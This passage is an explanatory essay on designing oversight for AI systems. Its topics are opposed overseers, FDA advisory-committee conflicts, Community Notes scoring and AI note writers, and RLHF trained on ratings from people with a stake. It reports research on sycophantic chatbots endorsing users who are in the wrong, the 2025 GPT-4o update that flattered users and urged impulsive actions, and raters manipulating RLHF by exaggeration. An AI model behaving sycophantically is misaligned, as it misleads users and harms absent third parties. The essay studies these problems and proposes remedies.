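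The usual argument for having large groups make yes-or-no decisions is Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is right more often than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) traces the theorem through later work on crowds. When each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote among three is right 65 percent of the time, and a majority vote among eleven is right 75 percent of the time. But if a shared stake makes each voter right only 40 percent of the time, the larger group is less reliable, with eleven voters reaching the right decision 25 percent of the time and three voters 35 percent.

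Opposed overseers also make agreement more informative. The landlord's approval of a deduction multiplied the odds that it was justified by only 1.04. The tenants' association would rather object, so suppose it accepts 60 of every 100 justified deductions and 10 of every 100 unjustified ones. Its acceptance then multiplies the odds by six. Each side also has a reason to look for evidence the other would leave out, such as the painter's invoice or an old photograph of the same marks, but this only works if both have the time and skill to look.

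### Four ways to combine them

The main designs differ in who can block a decision and what happens when the overseers cannot agree:

| Design | Who can block | On deadlock | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced panel with equal numbers from each side | Either side, if its members vote together | The rules must supply a default result or a tie-breaker | Several people's time on every case |
| One member chosen by each side, plus a neutral chair | Neither side alone | The chair sides with one member, or decides alone if the rules allow it | Three people's time for what is often one person's decision |
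| Both sides must agree | Either side | The default result stands | Delay, and the loss of good decisions that one side refuses |
| Random selection from a mixed pool | Whichever side has a majority in that draw | None, if an odd number of people vote yes or no | Luck in each case, and the work of keeping the pool balanced |

A balanced panel for the hallway case might consist of two landlords and two tenants from other buildings. If they split evenly, the outcome depends on the tie rule. If a tie leaves the deduction in place, the landlord's side needs only its own two votes to win. Whoever writes the tie rule therefore has as much influence as a panel member and should not come from either side.

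When each party chooses one member of a panel, those two members' votes often cancel, since arbitrators tend to lean towards whoever appointed them. The chair then decides, so the chair's selection and pay need as much care as an outside arbiter's. Requiring a majority for one exact figure can also distort the result, because a chair who thinks 200 euros is right may have to move towards whichever member is willing to bargain. Letting the chair's figure stand when there is no majority avoids this.

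A simpler version lets each side argue but not vote. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts whether to approve drugs, has used this arrangement for industry. According to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the two committees that review opioids each have eleven core voting seats, including one for consumers, and may have one nonvoting industry member. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry members wherever the law allowed, to reduce the appearance of industry influence. Removing them also takes a source of information out of the discussion, though companies can still present their own case at the meetings.

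Requiring both sides to agree suits decisions where a wrong action is much worse than no action, such as permanently deleting someone's account. It works badly when one side is happy with what happens if they don't agree. If the disputed 420 euros returned to the tenant automatically after thirty days, the tenant would have no reason to agree to any deduction. If the money stayed frozen until both signed, whoever needed it sooner would probably give in.

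Random selection is fair across many cases but not within each one. When half of a large pool leans each way, a panel of three comes entirely from one side a quarter of the time, and one side always has a majority. If the pool is unbalanced, larger panels favor the larger side more often. When 60 percent of the pool leans towards landlords, landlord-leaning members hold the majority on 65 percent of three-member panels and 75 percent of eleven-member panels, by the same arithmetic as the jury theorem.

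Mixing these designs seems best for small disputes. A deposit scheme could draw one landlord and one tenant at random from other buildings and accept any figure they both sign. A surveyor would decide only the cases where they disagree. If the pairs settled ten of the year's fifteen complaints, the surveyor's bill would fall from 4,500 euros to 1,500, though the scheme might also have to pay the pairs.

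### Drug advisers with ties to one company or several

The FDA's committees provide some of the best data on whether opposed interests reduce bias. Their members are often doctors and researchers who also consult for drug companies, own shares in them or give paid talks. Some have ties only to the sponsor, the company whose drug is under review, while others also have ties to competitors that may lose sales if the drug succeeds.

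Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour that members with no ties had. For members tied to both the sponsor and its competitors, the odds ratio was 1.16, which was not statistically significant. For members who sat on an advisory board only for the sponsor, the odds ratio was 4.97.

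If members without ties voted for the sponsor 60 percent of the time, these ratios would imply rates of about 69 percent for members tied only to the sponsor, 64 percent for those with ties on both sides, and 88 percent for those on the sponsor's advisory board alone. At a later conference covered by AJMC, a managed health care journal, Kanter put the overall difference for members with a tie to the sponsor at about 10 percentage points.

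The type of payment matters too. The summary of *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014) reports that shareholders and paid speakers with ties only to the sponsor also favoured it more than members without ties. Members who received speaking or similar fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely than untied members to vote for the sponsor.

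One interpretation is that competing payments offset each other, as opposed interests should. Another is that companies seek out experts who already like their products, while experts who work for many companies are less committed to any one drug. Nobody assigned the ties at random, so we can't tell from the votes which explanation is right. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) adds that industry ties may go with expertise, so an expert with ties who votes for a good drug may simply understand it better.

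The difference between the groups is also less certain than it looks. Judging from the p-value, the ratio for members with ties on both sides could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.8 to 1.8, which includes the 1.49 for members tied only to the sponsor. The study measured how favourable the votes were, not whether they were correct. It also compared individual members with one or several ties, so it did not test whether a committee decides better when its members' ties conflict.

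In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed eighteen studies and found no consistent link between members' ties and their votes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, an earlier analysis of 221 meetings found that removing every member with industry ties would not have changed any final result. A tie can still influence one member's vote without changing the committee's decision.

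Removing members with conflicts can also have side effects. Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that a law which effectively excluded such members led to a sharp drop in expertise and more votes for approval, the opposite of what one would expect if those members had been favoring drug approval. The safest lesson for choosing AI overseers is to be strict about people who work for only one side, particularly as its advisers. An evaluator who has worked for several rival developers may be a better choice than one who has worked for only one, though all the developers might still share an interest in lenient standards.

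### How Community Notes measures agreement between opposed raters

Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch on Twitter (now X), lets volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context to them. Other volunteers rate the notes, and a formula determines which ones everybody sees. The raters mostly have opposing political views rather than money at stake, but having a political side to defend creates much the same problem as having a financial stake.

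Under an early rule, a note needed 84 percent of its ratings to be "helpful". A large group from one political side could therefore push a note through. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement that they and others at Twitter developed:

Predicted rating = general mean + rater tendency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. Rater tendency is how generously someone rates overall. The viewpoints are positions on a scale, which the computer calculates from past ratings without any information about anyone's politics. The product of a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

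The computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings, with a penalty on large values. In the 2022 version, the penalty on note quality was five times as heavy as the one on viewpoints, so support that shared politics can explain adds little to a note's quality score. X showed a note if its quality score reached 0.40 and labelled it unhelpful at -0.08 or below. Notes in between were labelled "needs more ratings".

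For a simplified example, set the general mean at 0.30 and every rater's tendency at zero, and put the raters in two groups with viewpoints of +1 and -1. Three notes each get twenty ratings:

| Note | Helpful ratings from group +1 | Helpful ratings from group -1 | Total helpful | Note viewpoint | Note quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.20 | Not shown |
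| B | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0 | 0.60 | Shown |
| C | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0 | 0.50 | Shown |

For note A, the formula predicts 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 1 for the friendly group and 0.30 + 0.20 - 0.50 = 0 for the other group, which matches their ratings exactly. The old rule would have shown A and rejected C.

The table ignores the penalty, which matters most when a note has few ratings. In the version of the formula that Goyal and colleagues set out, the penalty works like adding imaginary ratings that pull the quality score towards zero. Four of these would lower note C's score from 0.50 to 0.42, and the note would still appear. If note C had only ten real ratings in the same proportions, its score would fall to 0.36 and it would not yet appear.

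Wojcik and colleagues tested different formulas for selecting notes by showing Twitter users posts with or without the notes. Notes selected by the old rule made users 22 percent less likely to agree with a misleading post, compared with 41 percent for notes selected by the new type of formula. Republicans in particular found the new selection more helpful, by about ten percentage points.

The formula needs a lot of data, so it would not work for the landlord's 150 decisions a year. It could work for the vendor if thousands of landlords and tenants each rated a sample of the agent's decisions about other people's flats. A ruling on wear and tear would then need support from both groups, even if far more landlords than tenants took part.

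### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers and its own team run AI systems that write notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this division of labour, in which people and AI both write notes but only people rate them. The human raters therefore oversee the AI's output before the public sees it.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that the daily number of notes rated helpful rose 86 percent in about a year. In June 2026 the largest AI writer, which the Community Notes team runs, produced 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of those shown, while using 22 percent of all ratings. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42 percent had notes only from AI and 30 percent had notes only from people.

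X limits how many notes AI writers can submit. A new writer must first pass automatic checks on 50 notes. After that, its daily quota depends on a score that rises with helpful notes and falls with unhelpful ones. A score of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows 500. These limits keep AI writers from exhausting the volunteers' time.

Miller and colleagues have a stake in their results because they work for SpaceXAI, the company behind both the notes and their main AI writer. Li and Bakker (2026) report an independent test in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters with neutral or left-leaning viewpoints scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

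X nevertheless showed 13 percent of these AI notes, compared with 18 percent of the human ones. The AI notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

These results show that raters with different views like many AI notes, but they don't show that the notes are correct. X's main AI writer trains on what raters have found helpful, so it could learn to sound fair to both sides without becoming more accurate. It also deletes its own notes when early ratings look bad, sometimes after only three ratings. That saves volunteers' time but gives the first few raters more influence.

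### Useful notes that never reach agreement

The most common criticism of Community Notes is that it publishes so few notes. Fortune (2025) reported on a study finding that more than 90 percent of proposed notes never reached the public. For notes in English, the share published fell from 9.5 percent in 2023 to 4.9 percent in early 2025. The Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* gives a running count of about 2.2 million notes, of which 10.9 percent are visible.

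Some unpublished notes are not useful, and some went unpublished because too few people rated them rather than because raters disagreed. DDIA, the institute behind the study that Fortune covered, found that 17 percent of English notes had never received a rating. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, 54 percent of the notes still waiting had fewer than the ten ratings effectively needed for publication. More raters would help those notes but would not resolve a real deadlock.

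X's Community Notes deadlocked after the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026. Posts on X falsely claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late count, and one of them got 4.6 million views. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) counted more than fifty notes correcting the claim, written by people and AI, none of which reached the required agreement. X shows no note by default, so people who wanted the claim to go uncorrected only had to withhold their support.

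Opponents can also remove a note that has already appeared. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that negative ratings from a small group of raters with different viewpoints contributed to the removal of notes that had been shown. When the researchers left out ratings that might be polarised, the notes' scores rose substantially. In one example from the Columbia Journalism Review, the owner of a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful, and the note lost its helpful status after about a day.

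New accounts are another weakness because the formula treats a rater with little history as politically neutral, and Goyal and colleagues point out that such a rater's opinion can have the most effect on a note's quality score. They propose giving more weight to raters whose past ratings tracked quality well after allowing for viewpoint. On data from before the 2024 US election, their method needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings for the same accuracy. It might speed up agreement and make manipulation harder, but it may not produce agreement if most raters on one side sincerely reject a fact.

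A defender of the system can reply that its strictness keeps notes accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97 percent of them entirely accurate, and a platform that published more freely would presumably make more mistakes. This argument is good when a missing note does little harm, but weaker during an election or a disaster, when a correct note that arrives a week later is nearly useless. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, Meta's Oversight Board warned about using such notes in repressive countries, some elections, and crises or conflicts. Under Meta's *Community Notes*, as on X, a post gets no note without enough agreement.

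An AI deployer that requires opposed overseers to agree should choose a default outcome for when they don't. It should set this default separately for each type of decision, based on which mistake does more damage. It should also set a deadline after which someone neutral decides. Community Notes has no such person because its designers wanted users, not the company, to control the result. A landlord's software vendor has no similar reason to leave a dispute unresolved.

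### When the affected people are absent

Combining opposed overseers protects only the people whose interests at least one overseer shares. Suppose the old tenant no longer answers emails, and the landlord asks the incoming tenant to help check the deduction. Landlords and tenants usually balance each other, but here both gain if the old tenant pays for fresh paint, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether the marks were ordinary wear.

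Sometimes nobody can name the affected people. If the vendor lowers the threshold at which a scuff counts as damage, the change will affect people who have not yet rented a flat. They can't complain, vote or choose a representative. One answer is to appoint an advocate for them.

The FDA has long combined overseers with opposing interests on its drug committees, which include a consumer representative for the general public and usually a patient representative for people with the illness under discussion. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied these representatives at 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 percent of the meetings, at least one of them was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11 percent, the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review.

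People at the meetings often did not hear about these connections. The FDA's disclosure form covers them in a section called "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2 percent of the form. Kanter and Mankowitz relied on public records, so they probably missed some ties. They did not test whether the ties changed anyone's vote, and an advocate may take part in a company-funded group and still represent patients well. But at least 60 percent of committee votes are not unanimous, so one or two advocates could sometimes decide the result.

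Members of the public can also speak at these meetings, and the evidence of bias is stronger for them. In Gentilini and colleagues' review, speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* describes a hearing on a Sprout Pharmaceuticals drug where many speakers who supported approval had received money from Sprout, for example for travel, or belonged to groups in a coalition campaigning for the drug. A company can easily fill a room with real patients who agree with it, while those who disagree may never learn about the hearing.

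Even if an advocate has no such ties, the people they represent can't dismiss them for doing the job badly, as a tenant can dismiss a bad lawyer, because those people don't yet know they will be affected. The advocate may gradually start to argue for their own opinions, or become too friendly with the people they meet every month. The advocate is also the public's only representative and has one vote out of eleven, so the other members can easily outvote them and still claim to have consulted the public.

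An advocate is still better than none if the appointment deals with these problems. Someone outside the deployer and the developer should choose and pay the advocate, for a fixed term. The advocate should disclose who funds any organisation they work with, whether or not the role is paid. Their task should be specific, such as finding out how a new threshold would affect tenants in old buildings, because nobody can judge their work if the task is just to "represent the public".

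The advocate also needs powers that do not depend on winning a vote. Access to the system's records and the right to delay a change while a neutral person reviews it would probably help the advocate more than a seat on the panel. The delay should have a time limit, since an advocate who answers to nobody could otherwise block every change. If a change is irreversible, however, the deployer should wait for the review to finish, however long it takes.

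The tenants' association could supply the advocate for the scuff threshold, a role in which its interest in future claimants is an advantage. The housing office, where one exists, could pay for the advocate's time and let the vendor try the new threshold on old photographs before using it on anyone's deposit. A year later, the office could ask thirty tenants who lost money under the new threshold what they would have wanted the advocate to say. If most of them would have objected to something the advocate accepted, the office should reopen the threshold and appoint a different advocate.

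## Training on feedback from people with a stake

Panels, arbiters and advocates review particular decisions or rule changes. When landlords' ratings train the deposit agent, landlords also influence decisions about tenants they don't know. A landlord who approves a deduction for a scuffed kitchen in March helps decide how much one of those tenants is charged for a hallway in June. The vendor probably wouldn't let that landlord rule on the tenant's case, but it may well collect the rating without considering its effect on later cases.

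### How a rating becomes a decision

Many developers train their systems with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The developer shows people two outputs for the same case and asks which is better. From many such choices, a computer fits a reward model, a formula that gives every possible output a score. The developer then adjusts the AI system so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often. A common formula links the scores of outputs A and B to the chance that a rater prefers A:

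Chance of preferring A = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Suppose that in 88 of 100 comparisons, landlords prefer a 420-euro deduction to a 200-euro one for the same hallway. The larger deduction then scores about 2 points higher, and training pushes the agent towards it. The calculation doesn't include the tenant's view. If all the raters are landlords, collecting more ratings only makes the agent better at predicting what landlords like.

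Ratings can be wrong whether or not the rater is honest. One landlord may sincerely see damage in the photographs, much as the bargaining students overrated their own side's case. Another may think 200 euros is fair but reject everything below 400, to teach the agent to ask for more. Methods that make lying pointless would stop the second landlord from doing this, but the first would still give the same ratings.

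### Sincere ratings from one side of a quarrel

The best evidence on sincere ratings comes from chatbots that give personal advice. These chatbots tend towards *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users or praising them more than the facts justify. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) compared eleven language models with people and found that, on average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51 percent of cases.

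The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other. People who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25 percent more "in the right" and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to the critical one. The imagined conflicts produced larger effects. When participants wrote to the other person, 50 percent apologised or admitted fault after an endorsing reply, compared with 75 percent after a critical one.

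Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and were 13 percent more likely to say they would return to it. A developer that trained a model on these ratings would teach it to endorse people who are in the wrong.

The other party to the quarrel never rates the answer, so the developer records a satisfied user even when that person misses out on an apology they might have received. The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so the rater had little reason to notice that anyone was missing. Participants often described the endorsing models as "objective" or "fair".

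The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler rather than endorsement making them more stubborn. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

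The two groups of researchers agree on what users prefer. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people more often said that their choice understood them best, while those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice. A single thumbs-up button records both reasons the same way. Asking separately whether a reply was pleasant and whether it was fair might help a little, though a rater who hears only one side will often answer yes to both.

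Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) are less worried in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave about 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Their chatbot mostly offered arguments for whatever the user already leaned towards, but talking to it still brought people with opposite leanings about a fifth of a standard deviation closer together. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic removed most of this effect, and users rated that version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale.

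These results suggest that users want some agreement but not more and more of it, and that many of them learn from a biased adviser. The results are less reassuring for third parties. In a game where one person decides how much to give another, choices can converge because selfish people give more or because generous people give less, and only the first helps the recipient. The thirty decisions also included no real quarrels with an absent partner or neighbour.

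### A ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the changes were released together, nobody can tell how much the ratings contributed.

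The checks before release had the same weakness as the training, because users supplied part of the training signal and then much of the evidence that the training had worked. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' approval. The vendor would make the same mistake if it trained the deposit agent on landlords' ratings and then tested the new version by asking twenty landlords whether they were happy with it.

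OpenAI said afterwards that it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests looked good. That gives the expert testers more power, although they work for the developer and have a stake in releasing on time.

### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the researchers found no significant trend in this imbalance since 2024.

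A more direct test for third parties is to describe the same conflict to a model twice, once from each side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) did this with 1,000 conflicts and four models, asking each time whether the narrator was in the wrong. A model that clears both narrators is siding with whoever asks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both in 82.3 percent of conflicts through its API, which other companies use to build the model into their products, and in 43.0 percent in DeepSeek's own consumer app.

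ChatGPT-5.3, by contrast, cleared both narrators about 24 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. Across all the forms of sycophancy that Klem and Peters measured, three of the four models did worse in the app than through the API. The vendor therefore can't rely on a published score for the model inside its agent. It needs to test the finished agent, for example by submitting the same hallway with the landlord's description of the marks and then with the tenant's.

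Real conversations look somewhat better. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations in which people asked the company's chatbot, Claude, what to do in their own lives. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of them, but in 25 percent of those about relationships. In one common pattern, Claude agreed that an absent person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. The rate was also higher in conversations where the user pushed back, at 18 percent against 9 percent. Anthropic used another of its own models to judge its own product, so an outside check would be useful.

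### Raters who exaggerate

A rater who understands how the training works can also try to manipulate it. An RLHF method is *strategyproof* if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters report. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods for combining different raters' preferences are not strategyproof.

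One of their proofs uses an example that fits the deposit agent well. Suppose the agent can follow policy A or policy B, and two features matter: how well the policy recovers landlords' costs, and how well it protects tenants from paying for ordinary wear. Policy A scores 0.5 on both features, while policy B scores 0.75 on costs and 0 on protection. A landlord cares only about costs and a tenant only about protection. The method adds together the weights they give each feature and picks the policy with the higher total.

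| Reports | Combined weights (costs, protection) | Total for A | Total for B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest: landlord (1, 0), tenant (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.75 | A |
| Landlord pretends to dislike protection: (1, -1) | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.75 | B |

The landlord cancels the tenant's vote by pretending to oppose something they don't care about. This raises the landlord's real benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and cuts the tenant's from 0.5 to 0.

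Raters normally choose between outputs rather than stating weights, but they can still exaggerate by pretending to be certain. If a rater honestly picks the larger deduction 60 percent of the time, the formula above, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry formula, gives a score difference of about 0.4. If the rater picks it 99 percent of the time instead, the difference becomes 4.6, more than eleven times as large.

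Even with more raters, one person can do great damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one rater disagrees with all the others and overstates a preference about a feature that matters little to anyone. The method treats the report as accurate and can produce a policy that is almost worthless to the group.

Asking people to rank several options gives them another way to skew the result. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), RLHF can behave like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. A landlord who wants a strict policy but fears that a moderate one will win can lower the moderate policy's score by ranking it below a lenient one.

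These results show what a strategic rater could do, but they don't measure how many raters do it. One anonymous person among a billion chatbot users has little reason to bother. A vendor with forty large landlords as customers should worry more, because each landlord supplies a noticeable share of the ratings and earns money from the result.

### Why a fully strategyproof method can be so bad

A strategyproof method guarantees that raters can't gain by misreporting their preferences, but it can produce a much worse policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k raters, any such method can do k times worse than the best policy, measured by the raters' average benefit, even with unlimited data.

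The proof treats training as an election in which the policies are the candidates. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose from the same two candidates.

A rule that always follows the first of five raters gives nobody a reason to lie, because that rater always gets their way and the other four have no influence. But the first rater's favourite policy might be worth 1 to them and 0 to the others, for an average of 0.2, while another policy is worth 0.99 to them and 1 to each of the others, for an average of 0.998. The rule would still pick the favourite, and the group would get about a fifth of what it could have had. Choosing between two fixed policies can be just as bad, since both may be nearly worthless to everyone.

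### The median method

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by adding assumptions and settling for a method that is approximately strategyproof. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from that rater's own choices, with a range of uncertainty around each estimate.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across the raters. Because the individual weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
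3. Score each policy by the worst result it could have within that range.
4. Choose the policy with the best worst-case score.

The median resists exaggeration here for the same reason as on a panel. Suppose five raters say how much weight the agent should give to landlords' repair costs, and their honest answers are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The mean and the median are both 0.4. If the last rater reports 5 instead of 0.6, the mean jumps to 1.28, but the median stays at 0.4. By reporting 1.6, this rater could bring the mean to exactly 0.6, the weight they want. They can move the median only by reporting less than 0.4, which moves it further from what they want.

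Limiting answers to a scale from 0 to 1 reduces how much a rater can distort the mean, but raters can still gain by misreporting. The last rater, for example, could report 1 and raise the mean to 0.48.

The full method assumes that each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, and that each rater's comparisons cover the whole range of policies the agent might adopt. It also assumes that the features can be set independently, so that some policy exists for every combination of high and low scores. The deposit case probably breaks this last assumption, because every euro that goes to the landlord comes from the tenant.

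If the assumptions hold, more data brings the method closer to being strategyproof. Quadrupling the number of comparisons from each rater halves the limit on what anyone can gain by lying. Adding raters brings the median closer to the group's average preference, but it also compounds the errors in estimating each person's weights. If the developer doubles the number of raters, each needs to make about four times as many comparisons to keep those errors from weakening the guarantee.

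A simpler defence may be to let raters report only which option they prefer, not how strongly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that RLHF then approaches a strategyproof rule that amounts to a separate vote on each issue. The drawback is that this ignores strength of feeling, which can matter. A tenant who can't pay for the next flat without the deposit would count the same as a landlord who is mildly annoyed.

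Developers could also pay raters to answer honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer prediction, a method that bases each rater's pay on how their answers relate to other people's, so that honest answers earn the most even when nobody knows the right answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real settings. In the deposit case, the payments would also have to compete with the 30,000 euros a year that the landlord keeps in deductions.

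### A median of users is still a users' median

Suppose the five raters in the example are all landlords. Using the median prevents the greediest from pulling the agent away from what the typical landlord wants, but it doesn't protect tenants. If all five sincerely give repair costs too much weight, the result will be biased, as it would be with any panel whose members share a bias.

If the vendor also asked five tenants, and they answered 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the median of all ten answers would be 0.2, half of what it was. That change comes entirely from whom the vendor asked, and no calculation on the landlords' answers could have produced it. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent the population the system should serve. When an AI system affects third parties, a group of users alone does not meet that condition.

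The proportion of landlords to tenants also matters. With ten landlords for every five tenants, the median would always fall among answers that landlords find acceptable. A vendor with more landlords than tenants among its users should therefore calculate each group's median separately and weight the two equally, or use another weighting it can defend publicly.

### Collecting feedback from the other side

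A developer can bring in the missing side in several ways:

| Who gives the feedback | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person affected by this decision | Facts that the user left out | Gains from one answer, and often can't see the exchange |
| People in the same position in other cases | The affected side's view, without money in this case | They know only what is in the file |
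| An association that represents the affected side | Experience of many similar cases | Has positions of its own to defend |
| A model playing the affected person | Low cost, and no one else sees the conversation | Has to guess from the user's account |

Privacy often rules out collecting feedback from the other people a decision affects. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their partner doesn't expect the partner to grade the reply. Feedback on deposit deductions is easier to collect, because the tenant receives the decision anyway and the vendor can add a question to the letter. "Is this deduction fair?" would mostly measure whether the tenant wants the money. Asking whether the photographs show the hallway as the tenant left it, or whether the marks were there at the start, would be more useful because the vendor can check the answers.

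The strongest experimental results come from models that play the other people in a user's conflict. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model list the people a user's conflict might affect and keep the three most relevant. The model wrote ten possible replies, some of them from those people's perspectives. It then played the user and each of the three people, accepting or vetoing each reply on their behalf. The researchers trained the model to prefer replies that everyone accepted to replies that someone vetoed.

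The researchers tested this on open models from four families. On average, the models cleared both sides of the same conflict in 62.9 percent of cases before training and 26.6 percent afterwards. When readers had judged a post's author to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author 75.0 percent of the time before training and 34.1 percent afterwards. But training also made Qwen3-8B, the model the researchers examined most closely, blame more people whom readers had cleared.

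Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained a version of the model to stay neutral, but this was not a good substitute. The model still accepted users' descriptions of events and validated their feelings, even when they described harming someone. When told about an affair, it assured the user that their feelings were valid and did not address the cheating.

The simulated people know only what the user chose to write, and the researchers warn that they may reflect the model's stereotypes. Their vetoes depend only on whether a reply endorses or criticises the user, so they can't correct a false claim about what happened. In the deposit case, a simulated tenant might veto every deduction and a simulated landlord every refund. That would presumably leave no reply that everyone accepts, and so nothing to train on. Real tenants who have no money in the case would probably teach the agent more. The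 vendor could compare the two on a few hundred old deductions before deciding which to use.

### Raters who don't know which side they are on

Another approach is to hide from raters which side they would be on. The philosopher John Rawls used this idea, which he called the veil of ignorance, to argue that people who don't know what position they will hold in a society have a reason to choose rules that are fair to everyone. The bargaining experiment offers some support, since students who learned their side only after reading the file disagreed much less.

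The closest test on language models hides the user's side from the model instead of from the raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their trained model with a method that rewrites the user's story in the third person before answering. The rewriting method did not match the trained model's performance across their four sets of tests. One reason may be that the rewritten story still contains only the facts the user chose to tell.

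Hiding the sides from human raters is difficult in a deposit dispute, because anyone can tell who wants the money. Many raters will also have been tenants or landlords. The vendor could instead split the question. One group would see only the photographs and the length of the tenancy, and judge how worn the wall looks for its age, without knowing that a deduction depends on the answer. The agent would learn about wear from their judgments and take the repainting price from the painter's invoice. This method doesn't work for advice about a marriage, where the facts and the blame are much harder to separate.

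### Written principles in place of ratings

A developer can also write a description of how the system should behave and train it to follow that description, so that training no longer depends on what raters like. Anthropic did this to reduce sycophancy in Claude's relationship advice. It invented conversations in which users push back or give a lot of one-sided detail, and had Claude write two replies to each. A separate copy of Claude then graded how well the replies followed Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act.

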